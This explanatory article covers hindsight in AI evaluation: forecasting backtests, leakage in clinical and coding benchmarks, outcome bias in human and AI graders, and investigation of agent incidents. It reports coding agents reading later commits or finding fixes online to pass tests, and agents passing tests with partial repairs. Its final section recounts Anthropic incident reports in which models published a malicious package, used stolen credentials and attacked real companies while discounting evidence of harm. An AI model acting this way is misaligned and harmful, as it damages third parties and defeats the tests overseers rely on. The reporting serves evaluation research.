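A live test doesn't require rebuilding past information, but it is slow. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) reports that the company can test a change to its agent on 1,907 past questions within hours, for about $2,000. In a live tournament, it would wait months for the answers. By then the news, the questions and the competitors would have changed, and the company could not rerun the old version under the same conditions.

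A backtest can also include far more questions than a live test. On 1,810 questions, FutureSearch's agent led its closest rival by 0.010 on the Brier scale, with a margin of error of about 0.003. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so on 300 live questions it would be about 0.007, and a lead of 0.005 could easily be chance.

A team that keeps adjusting its agent to the same past questions may make improvements that work only on those questions. FutureSearch therefore treats live tournaments, where others do the scoring, as the final test. It also says its backtests rank systems much as live questions do, but the company sells its forecaster, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

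Evaluators can save the relevant pages whenever they ask a live question. The first forecasts are then a clean live test, and later models can try the same question with the same pages. This reuse becomes less reliable once models are trained on data from after the question was asked. Liptay and colleagues reported in April 2026 that Claude Opus 4.7, which has a January 2026 cutoff, appeared to be using later information on their questions from October 2025.

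## How does hindsight enter tests built from medical records and code histories?

Evaluators also build tests for medical and coding agents from past cases. The as-of date is the moment a patient arrived at the hospital, or the moment before a programmer fixed a bug, but evaluators rarely start from documents written at that moment. Doctors write a discharge summary when the patient leaves, after they know the diagnosis, and programmers keep adding to a code repository long after the fix. Evaluators have to remove this later information when they turn such a record into a test case.

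### What a summary adds to a patient's arrival

*Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (Zhu, Li and Mao, 2026) illustrates the problem with an invented patient. The notes from her arrival describe a 68-year-old woman with weakness, a fast pulse, low blood pressure and a history of arthritis. A summary based on her discharge record describes two days of black, tarry stools, lightheadedness on standing, and daily ibuprofen for knee pain. The summary doesn't name the diagnosis, but these details point to bleeding in the digestive tract. She may have mentioned them on arrival, or the summary's writer may have picked them out because the diagnosis was already known.

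In a typical test, a diagnostic agent reads a short description of a patient, orders examinations, receives the results and gives a diagnosis. Developers often have a language model write the description from the discharge summary. If the agent orders an examination the patient never had, another model, called the simulator, makes up a result. The simulator has usually read the whole record, including the final diagnosis.

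Hindsight could therefore reach the agent through the diagnosis given to the simulator, the rest of the record given to it, or the description of the patient. Zhu and colleagues measured all three in an audit called HindAudit. They used 27,489 emergency admissions covering 50 common groups of diagnoses, taken from MIMIC-IV, a database of patient records from one US medical center.

### Little leakage through the simulator

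Zhu and colleagues gave simulators the patient's history and diagnosis, the history alone, or only the patient's sex and main complaint. They trained statistical models to infer the diagnosis from real laboratory results, then applied the models to the simulated results. If the simulators leaked the diagnosis, their results should have pointed to it more strongly than real results did.

The hypothesis and decision rule for each test were recorded before it was run. None of the five tests of the simulators found leakage. Telling a simulator the diagnosis made the diagnosis recoverable in at most 1.4% more cases, and the simulated results were always less informative than real ones. By one measure, simulators made by prompting ordinary language models kept 16–32% of the diagnostic signal in real results, while one trained on hospital records kept 72%.

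This doesn't rule out that simulated results reveal the diagnosis. The agent in the planned tests made little use of laboratory results, diagnosing 20.7% of patients correctly with real results and 19.6% with none. Zhu and colleagues later tested a stronger agent on 175 patients with conditions usually diagnosed from laboratory tests. Its top five answers included the true diagnosis 8 percentage points more often with simulated results than with real ones, possibly because real patients often have some normal results where a textbook would predict abnormal ones. The simulator changed 61% of these normal results to the textbook value when it had the full record, compared with 39% when it had only the complaint. This analysis was small and unplanned, and the audit did not cover simulated scans or other written reports, which leave more room for hints about the answer.

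### A large effect in the description

The description made a much bigger difference. Four language models read 1,053 cases in four versions and chose the most likely of the 50 diagnosis groups. The reconstruction of the patient's arrival combined the triage record (the first assessment in the emergency department, including vital signs) with allergies, earlier illnesses and family history.

| What the models read | Correct diagnoses | Correct with diagnosis names deleted |
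|---|---|---|
| Sex and main complaint | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Reconstruction of arrival | 25.4% | 21.4% |
| Benchmark-style summary | 39.7% | 36.1% |
| Discharge history | 45.3% | 41.7% |

Zhu and colleagues found these gaps in an exploratory analysis, then registered a replication on 1,091 other patients from the same database. Accuracy was again higher with the summaries than with the reconstruction, by 11.1 points, and it was 18.1 points higher with the discharge histories than with the reconstruction. Writing style explains little of this, since rewriting the reconstruction as a narrative raised accuracy by only 1.5 points. The size of the gap depends on the prompt. With different wording, one model's advantage from the discharge history shrank from 20.7 points to 7.1.

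Developers usually try to remove hindsight by rejecting summaries that state the diagnosis. The summaries in the table had already passed such a filter, which rejected about a third of the originals. Deleting the remaining diagnosis names from every version lowered all the scores by 3–5 points, so the gaps were almost unchanged. The models could still use symptoms, synonyms and abbreviations, such as "melena", the medical word for black stools. Replacing the names with a placeholder made a simple text classifier more accurate (52.5%, up from 49.1%), probably because the number and position of the placeholders were clues.

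The gap is only an upper bound on the effect of hindsight because the reconstruction lacks information the doctor had. MIMIC-IV contains no notes from the doctor's first conversation with the patient, and a doctor might well have asked a weak patient about her stools. If such notes would have raised accuracy to 35%, hindsight would account for only about 5 of the 14 points between the reconstruction and the summary. The bound also requires the reconstruction to be free of hindsight, but its list of earlier illnesses came from the discharge summary. That list probably added little hindsight, since the reconstruction scored almost the same as the complaint alone.

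### Why the rankings barely moved

Zhu and colleagues also tested six agents that could order up to eight examinations and receive the real results. The agents averaged 30.7% with the reconstruction and 37.9% with the summary. Only one of the 15 pairs of agents ranked in a different order between the two, which gives a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of (14 − 1)/15 = 0.87.

The agents' ranking was mostly stable because the summary raised every agent's score by a similar amount, between 4.9 and 8.6 points, while their scores with the reconstruction ranged from 22.5% to 38.7%. A hospital could use such a test to tell a strong agent from a weak one, but not to estimate how often either would be right in clinical use. For agents of similar strength, even the ranking is uncertain. The two that changed places were 2.6 points apart with the reconstruction and 0.7 with the summary.

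### Choosing evidence before knowing the results

An agent given a complete record also doesn't have to decide which questions to ask or which tests to order, because someone already has. Ling (2026), in *From Hindsight to Foresight*, measured how hard those decisions are, using 181 cases that a model had diagnosed correctly from the complete record. In the foresight condition, the model started with the patient's initial presentation and requested one piece of evidence at a time. In the hindsight condition, the same model first read all the evidence, but not the diagnosis, and ranked the most useful facts. A fresh run of the model then made a diagnosis from the top-ranked facts.

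After three requests, the model was right in 33.1% of cases with foresight and 73.5% with hindsight. After twelve, the figures were 52.5% and 77.3%. Part of the difference arose because many requests repeated an earlier one or matched nothing in the record, so three requests produced only about two new facts. But when Ling gave the hindsight condition the same number of facts, the model was still right in 63.0% of cases. Letting the model choose from a menu of available evidence, with the results hidden, did not help.

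The hindsight condition resembles writing a discharge summary because the model sees all the results when it selects facts. Accuracy after three requests more than doubled in this condition, even though no one revealed the diagnosis. Selecting facts in hindsight could therefore plausibly account for much of the gap in HindAudit, though this result doesn't show how much.

A scan may rank first in hindsight only because of what it happened to show, so failing to request it was not necessarily a mistake. Ling accepts that some of the gap may be unavoidable. The percentages also overstate ordinary clinical accuracy, because the study left out cases the model could not solve with the full record. It is unclear which model produced the main results, because the paper's main text names GPT-5.5, but its appendix names DeepSeek-V3.2 and describes GPT-5.5 as the grader.

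### How a bug fix becomes a test

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test, contains 500 real bug fixes from twelve popular Python projects. According to the research group Epoch AI, SWE-bench's developers collected code changes that the projects had accepted, along with the bug reports, known as issues, that prompted them. They kept only fixes that also changed the project's automatic tests. The agent receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and the tests determine whether its repair works.

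The code comes in a repository managed by Git, a program that stores each saved change as a commit. Returning a repository to an old version restores the old files but does not necessarily delete the later commits, and one of those is the fix. The agent can then read the answer during the test, even if it never saw the fix in training. (Memorized solutions, which can cause a drop in scores at a model's cutoff, are a separate problem.)

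An agent with internet access may also find the fix on the project's public page, in a newer release of the software, or in comments developers later added to the issue. Even the programs installed on the test machine can reveal that a fix exists. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a report from the coding-tool company Cursor, describes a task based on a 2019 bug in the program jq. The agent could not reproduce the bug because the installed copy of jq was too new. It concluded that someone had already fixed the bug and started looking for the fix.

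### What the later code was worth

CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, reported in November 2025 that users of SWE-bench Verified had discovered agents reading later commits. CAISI also searched its own test logs and found that OpenAI's o3 had used newer code to solve 2 of 498 tasks, and that Claude Opus 4 had viewed later commits but never the fix. These counts are a minimum, since the search could have missed cases.

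Members of the SWE-bench team called the flaw an ordinary bug. They had believed their code already hid the later history, and they thought only recent models had exploited the flaw, in a small fraction of tasks. They removed the later commits from the test environments and, according to Jain, did more cleaning in early 2026.

Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, found that the flaw remained in a multilingual version of the test because the cleaning code worked only on Python projects. They removed the later commits from its 300 tasks in other languages and retested eight models. Claude Opus 4.7's score fell by 8 points and Kimi 2.6's by 5, and no model's score rose. They ran each model only once, so the smaller changes could be chance.

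In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro because of contamination. But the public version of SWE-bench Pro also contained later commits. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, ran models five times on its 731 tasks, with and without those commits. Jain deleted the whole history and blocked most internet access. The table shows some of their results on SWE-bench Pro.

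| Study | What it removed | Model | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Later commits | Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.5% | 50.6% |
| | | GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| | | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0% | 54.5% |
| | | Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.8% | 43.4% |
| Jain | All history and most internet access | Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| | | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |

Here the leak did change the rankings. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from third to eighth among the 13 models in Gupta and colleagues' main comparison, although the scores around eighth place are too close to separate reliably. Later commits help only agents that look for them, whereas a hospital summary helps every agent that reads it. When Gupta and colleagues told Qwen3.6-27B to inspect the history, its score on the uncleaned tasks rose from 51.4% to 66.8%.

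Jain had a model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8. According to that review, the agent had found the fix on the internet in 57% of the runs and in the repository's history in 9%. Blocking the internet also removes documentation that a programmer could legitimately have read, so the drop in score is an upper bound on the leakage, much like the gap in HindAudit. Cursor has a commercial interest in such comparisons, but the score of its own model, Composer 2.5, fell the most.

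The two studies' results differ for Claude Opus 4.6. Its score fell by 6.9 points when Gupta and colleagues removed later commits, but by less than 1 point under Jain's stricter conditions. Jain notes that the wording of the prompt affects how often agents look for existing fixes, which might explain the difference. If so, the inflation measured with one prompt may not apply to another.

### Separating the case from its answer

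Evaluators now use several controls against hindsight. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a version of the test with no network access and no history from after the original issue. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) bars agents from using certain commands to inspect the history. Where it can't disable those commands, it counts a successful run as a failure if the agent used one. This penalizes an agent for reading old commits as well as later ones.

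*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) uses repositories with only a single commit. In one of its examples, where the history was available, an agent searched it to understand why a bug had returned, found a commit with the change it needed, and copied it almost line for line. The paper describes this as a reasonable strategy that any developer might use, and attributes the problem to the test's design. According to the paper, the answer to a recurring bug may also already be in an older commit. A developer at the time could have read that commit, so it belongs in the agent's information set. Deleting the whole history therefore removes legitimate evidence as well as preventing leakage.

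For both kinds of test, an evaluator should build the case from records timestamped no later than the decision and treat anything written afterwards as part of the answer.

| Case | Give to the agent | Treat as part of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency patient | Triage record, and notes and results available at the time | Discharge summary, final diagnosis, later results |
| Software bug | Code and history up to the as-of date, the issue as it then read, software versions available then | The fix and its tests, later commits, releases and comments |

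The relevant time is when the information became available, not when the event it describes took place. If a nurse takes blood at 9:00 and the laboratory reports the result at 11:00, a doctor deciding at 10:00 does not have the result.

Some information the doctor had at the time, such as what the patient said on arrival, survives only in later records. For these cases, Zhu and colleagues recommend reporting a score based on arrival records next to the score from the fuller description. In their data, a fair score for the four models probably lies between the 25.4% from the reconstruction and the 39.7% from the summaries.

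## How does knowing the outcome change the grade an evaluator gives?

Even if the agent being tested has no information from after its decision, the person or program grading it usually does. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how knowing the outcome changes people's judgments. More recently, researchers have run similar experiments on language models, which now do much of the grading.

### People who know the result

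In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked people to read about a war between British and Gurkha forces in Nepal in 1814 and estimate the chances of four possible outcomes. One group read only the description. He told each of the other groups that a different one of the outcomes had happened. People who were told no outcome put the chance of a British victory at about 34% on average, while those told that the British had won put it at about 57%. In a second experiment, he asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the result, and their estimates for that result were still too high.

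People also misremember their own forecasts. *Postdiction* describes a study in which people later overestimated how well they had predicted the results of President Nixon's visit to China.

Baron and Hershey's 1988 experiments measured how knowing the outcome changes the grade people give a decision. In one of their cases, a 55-year-old man has chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but some patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of survey answers from over 2,000 people, includes a rerun of this case. One group read that the operation succeeded and another that the patient died, and both rated the decision from −3 (very bad) to 3 (excellent). The average rating was 1.66 after a success and 0.88 after a death. The stated risk of dying was 8% in the success version and 2% in the other,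 so people gave the safer decision the lower rating.

Baron and Hershey's first experiment had only 20 participants, each of whom rated decisions with both good and bad outcomes. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated it with 692 people, each of whom saw only one kind of outcome. Ratings were 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher after good outcomes, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original. The figures are not directly comparable because the designs differ, but people who see both outcomes can notice that the decisions are alike and grade them consistently. A grader of real decisions sees only one outcome, like the participants in the 2023 study. The effect was still 0.64 standard deviations among people who said that outcomes should not count, though the estimate is imprecise (95% interval 0.21 to 1.08).

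*Complexity in simulation-based education* cites a review that found over 800 published articles on hindsight bias, in fields including medicine, finance and law. Cheung and Wang describe a 1995 legal study in which people who knew an accident had happened thought it had been more likely and judged the earlier conduct more harshly.

### When the result is legitimate evidence

Baron and Hershey accept a bad result as a clue when the grader cannot see what the agent knew. The clue can be a strong one. Suppose that half of a company's agents read the test log before deploying a patch and half do not. Patches from the first half fail 10% of the time and patches from the second half 40%. If the evaluator knows only that a patch failed, the chance that the agent skipped the log is

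(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 80%.

Some people who marked the physician down may have reasoned this way, suspecting that he had overlooked something the description left out. This explanation is less convincing for those who said outcomes should not count. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* holds that outcomes can serve as a direct measure of decision quality only under strong assumptions, for example that the decision-maker has the right incentives and enough information to learn the real probabilities.

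### Telling a model what happened

Matsuura and colleagues (2026) studied how language models' judgments change when the models see a patient's later history. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) reports that the models' judgments shifted with the outcome in a way consistent with hindsight bias. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) cites a 2024 study of legal responsibility in which hindsight affected models much more than people.

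Jhang's own experiment, which he registered before collecting the main data, tested more recent models on 90 everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. A model first estimated how likely each outcome was. In separate sessions, it was told that one of them had happened and estimated how likely that outcome would have seemed from the situation alone. Only some of these later prompts included an instruction to set the outcome aside.

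With the instruction, the models gave the known outcome a slightly lower probability than they had in foresight. Allowing for the margin of error, the drop was at least 1.2 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, it was at least 0.3 at the low reasoning setting and 2.4 at the high one. The instruction lowered Sonnet's estimates by 3.9 points and Gemini's at the high setting by 0.9. It seems to have overcorrected, although Gemini's estimates at the high setting were apparently below its foresight estimates even without it.

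These effects are all small, and Jhang had decided in advance that a difference of less than 5 points would have little practical interest. The answer format mattered about as much as the instruction. When Gemini at the high setting gave five weighted estimates instead of one, the shift from its foresight estimate rose by more than 4 points.

Li and colleagues had less success when they told forecasting models to ignore later events, which closed only about half of the gap. One possible reason is that Jhang's models had one identifiable sentence to set aside, whereas a forecasting model has to ignore facts scattered through its weights. A long patient record or incident log may be more like the second case. Jhang's situations were also public, so the models may have seen them in training. The task was to estimate probabilities, so the results don't show whether a model with information about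 a failure would grade the decision fairly.

### Judges that see only the final reply

AI judges can also give too much weight to the end of a task because they see nothing else. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) tested this on a simulated customer-support desk, using copies of correct runs with one fault planted in each, such as issuing a refund without checking whether the customer was eligible. If the customer happened to be eligible, the refund and the reply were the same as in the correct run, even though the agent had skipped a required check.

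Four of the six types of fault left the final reply unchanged. A judge model with 14 billion parameters, which saw only the customer's request and the reply, flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type. But it had detected nothing, because it saw the same text in the matching correct runs and flagged them exactly as often. An evaluator who tested the judge only on faulty runs would have concluded that it worked fairly well.

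When Mohammadi showed the same model every step and told it to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 correct runs. When the model saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, the gap between its flag rates on the faulty runs and the matching correct ones was 69 percentage points instead of 100. A judge therefore needs both the record of the decision and an instruction to assess it. However, the step-checking judge caught only 9 of 50 cases in which the agent had added an invented promise to its reply. The faults were also artificial, and a real agent's mistakes may be harder to spot.

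A judge might not use the steps even when it can see them. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reproduces a catalogue of biases that includes "fallacy oversight", in which a judge ignores errors in the reasoning and looks only at whether the final result is correct.

### Coding agents that pass by luck

Coding tests usually count a repair as a success if it passes the project's automatic tests. In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) looked at how agents reached 1,136 such successes on 47 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For each task, they merged several successful runs into a map of approaches known to work. They then scored every other run by how much of the map it covered and how sensibly it moved from reading the code to editing and testing it. They classified 122 of the successes (10.7%) as "Lucky Passes".

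| Model | Runs that passed | Rank by pass rate | Rank by process score | Lucky share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.9% | 1 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% | 2 | 1 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 3 | 6 | 18.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.9% | 5 | 8 | 23.2% |
| GPT-4o | 34.9% | 8 | 3 | 4.1% |

About a third of the lucky passes came from agents that tried one change after another until something worked. Another third were partial repairs that passed because the tests did not cover the rest of the bug. In about a sixth, the agent made a short change and never checked it.

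The label "lucky" is only partly justified. Sahoo and colleagues set their cutoff at the score that best separated passing runs from failing ones in a pilot study, so a lucky pass is roughly a success that looks like a failure. They also built the maps only from runs that had passed. Both choices use outcomes to build a score that was meant to look past them. They list 15 of the 122 lucky passes as valid solutions that took an unusual route, and without those the share of lucky passes is 9.4%. Trying changes until the tests pass may be wasteful, but it can also be a reliable method when tests are easy to run. Running the agent on the same task many times would be the direct way to find out whether a success was luck, because a lucky success should not happen often.

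The partial repairs are the clearest cases of bad decisions with good results. Training a new model on every run that passed would teach it to copy these repairs.

### Lessons written after bad luck

Some AI agents write themselves a lesson after each task and read it before the next one. If the result was due to chance, the lesson may lead them to abandon a good decision. Nakayashiki tested this in October 2026 with 11 models and 256 invented tasks, such as exporting sales records. Each task offered two tools. In one sample task, the better tool had worked in 202 of its last 240 runs and the worse one in 145 of 240. One more failure would lower the better tool's success rate only from 84.2% to 83.8%, still far above the other's 60.4%.

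Each model read an account of a previous run and wrote a lesson from it, using instructions from ReasoningBank, an existing memory system that has one prompt for successes and another for failures. A fresh session of the same model then received the full log, the result of the previous run and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

After the better tool had failed by chance, the models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time with the lesson and 0.4% with an irrelevant note in its place. The models could see the log in both cases, so the lesson gave them no new evidence about the tools. When the worse tool had succeeded by chance, the lesson had almost no effect, and the models chose that tool again 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note.

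The table shows how often models chose the worse tool after the better one had failed. The last two columns show the results of two attempts to fix this. One added a note telling the writer to judge the decision only by what was known before the outcome. The other used the same instructions after successes and failures and allowed the writer to recommend no change.

| Model | Standard lesson | Irrelevant note | Lesson with added note | Same instructions for both results |
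|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 models | 11.6% | 0.4% | 7.5% | 3.1% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 4.3% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 0.0% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 0.0% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

With the standard lesson, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after the chance failure. One of Opus's lessons described a single failure as "expected variance".

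ReasoningBank's prompt for failures instructs the model to work out why the run failed and how to prevent it, which assumes that something was wrong with the decision. Nakayashiki suggests this as a cause but did not test it separately. The effect was also about four times as large when the log lacked a statement that failures were independent. In those tasks, it might have been reasonable to suspect that the better tool had just broken, so not every switch was a clear mistake.

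The new instructions could keep an agent from learning from failures that are signs of a lasting fault. The experiment did not test this, because none of its failures was a sign of one. It also covered only a single lesson, read once, while a working agent may accumulate hundreds.

### Options that hindsight makes risky to keep

In Cheung and Wang's model, a physician may leave a promising experimental treatment out of her options because she expects critics to judge her in hindsight. Fear of criticism distorts her decision about which options to have, but it doesn't change which one she chooses from a given set. The best result in hindsight is the same whatever she picks from that set, so she still does best by choosing the treatment with the highest expected value.

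A decision-maker has no reason to avoid an option just because it is never the best in hindsight. Their example has two equally common types of patient and a test that identifies the type correctly 60% of the time. One ordinary treatment is worth 10 to the first type and 1 to the second, and the other is worth 5 to the first and 6 to the second. Suppose we add a compromise treatment worth 7 to the first type and 5 to the second. It is never the best for either type, but it is the best choice when the test indicates the second type, because the patient's type is still uncertain.

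| Options | Average value to patients | Average with perfect hindsight | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary treatments | 6.0 | 8 | 2.0 |
| With the compromise | 6.1 | 8 | 1.9 |
| With the experimental treatment | 6.5 | 10 | 3.5 |

The experimental treatment helps patients five times as much as the compromise. But if a unit of shortfall matters to the physician more than a quarter as much as a unit of value to patients, she will prefer to add the compromise. Cheung and Wang apply the same reasoning to managers, who may explore many projects but keep the rejected ones off the official record. Similarly, if a developer penalized an AI agent whenever an option it had listed would have turned out better than the one it chose, the agent might learn to list fewer options.

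### Separating skill from luck

An evaluator who knows the true probabilities doesn't need to use outcomes. In Nakayashiki's experiment, choosing a tool that works 84% of the time is better than choosing one that works 60% of the time, regardless of which fails next. Evaluators who build simulated tasks can always score decisions this way.

For real events, the true chance is unknown, so the evaluator has to use outcomes. The only part of a forecast's expected Brier score that reflects skill is the squared gap between the forecast and the probability that the available information supports. If that probability is 50% and the forecast is 60%, this part is 0.01 and luck accounts for the other 0.25. The actual score is 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not. Either way, it differs from its average of 0.26 by 0.1, which is ten times the loss from poor judgment.

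Averaging over *n* independent questions reduces the spread to 0.1/√*n*. For the loss of 0.01 to equal two standard errors, the usual threshold for a convincing difference, we need

0.01 = 2 × 0.1/√*n*, so *n* = 400.

Even with 400 questions, the measured difference would exceed the threshold only about half the time. The evaluator would need about 800 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the questions come in groups of four that always resolve the same way, 400 of them provide only as much information as 100 independent questions.

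Evaluators can reduce the effect of luck by giving two forecasters the same questions. Suppose every event has a 30% chance, and one forecaster always says 30% while the other always says 40%. If they answered separate sets of questions, they would need about 1,700 each for the expected difference between their scores to reach two standard errors. If they answered the same questions, they would need about 340, because a surprising result hurts both scores.

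### Keeping the result from the grader

The surest way to keep the outcome from affecting a grade is to withhold it from the evaluator. Telling evaluators to disregard it is less reliable, as Fischhoff's second experiment and the added note in Nakayashiki's experiment both showed. But someone still has to see the later evidence to check whether the agent used information it should not have had. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), which audits clinical AI systems, uses two separate passes. One grades the clinical quality of each decision. The other includes the later evidence and, instead of grading quality, records whether the system invented a fact, claimed to know a test result that had not yet come back, or openly relied on later evidence. The last count is a minimum, because a system can use later evidence without mentioning it.

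An evaluator can hide the outcome of an AI agent's decision by cutting the record off when the decision was made, before any error message or complaint. The choice of cases can also reveal the outcome. If a company reviews only failed deployments, graders know how each one ended, so the company should mix in a random sample of successes. A model used as a judge should have been trained before the outcome became public.

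Grading before anyone knows the result avoids most of these problems. An evaluator can grade a sample of deployments on the day they happen and lock the grades, but most of the effort then goes to decisions that turn out not to matter. If that takes too much work, the evaluator can at least set the grading criteria beforehand, as Piran's panel does.

An evaluator can also measure a judge's outcome bias by giving the judge two versions of a record that are identical up to the decision, one ending in success and the other in failure. The judge should see them in separate sessions. Any consistent difference between the grades is then due to the ending.

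A judge that does not know the outcome can still grade badly. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026) describes an AI judge that gave its highest rank to the advisory system with the worst decisions, which recommended too many interventions in long, confident prose. The paper measured decision quality against an artificial standard, not real results, and it warns against generalizing from one case. Still, it gives evaluators a reason to check locked grades against outcomes later, over many decisions. If the deployments a judge graded as sound fail as often as comparable ones it graded as careless, the judge is probably responding to something other than decision quality.

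## How do investigators work out what an agent knew when it caused harm?

Incident investigators start out knowing about the harm, whereas an evaluator can hide the outcome from a grader. Investigators have to use logs to reconstruct what information the agent had, then find out which parts of it influenced the decision. In 2026, AI models attacked real computer systems during several cybersecurity tests, and the reports on these incidents show how much investigators can reconstruct.

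### Rebuilding the record

Suppose the agent in the patch example deployed a faulty patch last week. The investigator first establishes which version of the model was running and what its system prompt contained, since another version might have behaved differently. Next, the investigator recovers the text that was in the context window before each action. The full log is not enough for this, because it also includes material that the surrounding software had already cut from the window or replaced with a summary. The investigator then lists what each tool returned and which stored notes the software had loaded.

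The investigator also records when each item reached the agent. An error report that arrived after the agent deployed a patch can be evidence against the decision to leave the patch in place, but not against the decision to deploy it.

Knowing what information the agent had does not show which information it used. To test whether a fact affected the decision, the investigator replays the agent many times from just before the decision, first with nothing changed and then with that fact changed. Another program simulates the results of the agent's actions, so that nothing happens in the real world. If the agent deploys in 80 of 100 unchanged replays but in only 10 of 100 when the test log is changed to show a failure, the decision depended on the log. If it deploys in 80 either way, the log made no difference. Without the unchanged replays, the investigator could mistake the model's ordinary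 variation for an effect of the changed fact.

### A model that was told it had no internet access

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents. In each, a model had to find hidden data by breaking into a fictional target. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

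In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew that interpretation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based only on what the model said it believed.

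Mythos 5 settled on its plan at about action 70 and published the package at about action 1,400. The table shows when it received some of the evidence.

| Evidence | When it reached the model | What it suggested |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt ruled out internet access | Start | A simulation |
| A document in the exercise seemed to invite this approach | Before the plan | A simulation |
| Several public internet services responded | By action 59 | The real internet or a copy of it |
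| PyPI's registration page had protection against bots | Action 81 | The real internet |
| The plan required steps unlikely to belong to an exercise, such as finding money | Actions 300–560 | The real internet |
| Outside machines installed the package | After publication | The real internet |

The last item counts against the model's use of the credentials and its work on a second package, which it was preparing when its session ended, but not against its decision to publish.

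Anthropic judged how Mythos 5 should have interpreted the evidence by showing fresh copies of the model each tool result from the incident in isolation. The copies attributed 79% of the results to real systems. During the incident, the model clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet in only 1% of its written thoughts. It attributed the evidence to the simulation in 72% and ignored the question of whether it was real or simulated in the rest.

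The copies didn't know how the incident had ended, so their judgments were free of hindsight. But they also lacked legitimate information, since they saw each result without the preceding context, including the statement that there was no internet access. Suppose that this statement justified putting the chance of a real internet connection at only 1%, and that each new result was three times as likely to come from the real internet as from a simulation. After one result, the chance would be about 3%, and the model would be right to keep assuming a simulation. After five independent results, it would be

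3⁵ / (3⁵ + 99) = 243/342 ≈ 71%.

The actual results were not independent, because a thorough copy of the internet would produce all of them, so the chance should have risen more slowly. The 79% also covers the whole run, so it doesn't measure how strong the evidence was at action 70. The model's reading is much easier to defend then than at action 1,400.

### Why Anthropic still judged the conduct misaligned

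Anthropic faults Mythos 5 for biased reasoning and for recklessness, meaning a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. This verdict does not depend on establishing what the model believed. The main evidence for recklessness comes from replays that began at action 67. When signs of a real internet connection were added, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. It still took actions outside the test environment in about 45% of replays, the same share as without those signs.

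Carrying on might have been reasonable if the remaining chance of harm was tiny. When a questioner interrupted one replay and asked for the chance that the target was real, the model answered 5%. Suppose that completing the exercise is worth 1 unit and attacking a real third party costs 100. At 5%, the expected value of the attack is

0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 100 = −4.05,

and the attack is worthwhile only if the chance is below about 1%. These stakes are invented, but they show that a model can fail by its own estimate, even if the evidence supported that estimate. Asked why it was going ahead, the model lowered the figure to 1–2% or less, although it had learned nothing new. In 56% of similar exchanges, it withdrew its admission that harm was possible, and in only 7% did it stop or limit what it was doing.

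The model could respond to clear evidence. When the researchers added a line saying that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it. Anthropic also found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the assigned task.

### A real company and a lucky stop

In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was nearly identical to its fictional target's. In its written reasoning, the model described the company's website and users as real, so it had not mistaken them for a simulation. Anthropic used replays to find out why it went ahead.

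| Added to the record | Replays with any action against the company's system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A registration record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| A notice that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Evidence about permission made a large difference, but more evidence that the company was real made almost none. Opus 4.7 apparently assumed that the organizers had arranged access, and it questioned this in only 1.5% of replays.

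An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real and concluded that it was a replica. Fresh copies of the model attributed 66% of the evidence it had gathered to the real internet, compared with 31% in its own reasoning. After reaching its conclusion, the model broke into unrelated systems, but it eventually recognized a real company's name and stopped attacking.

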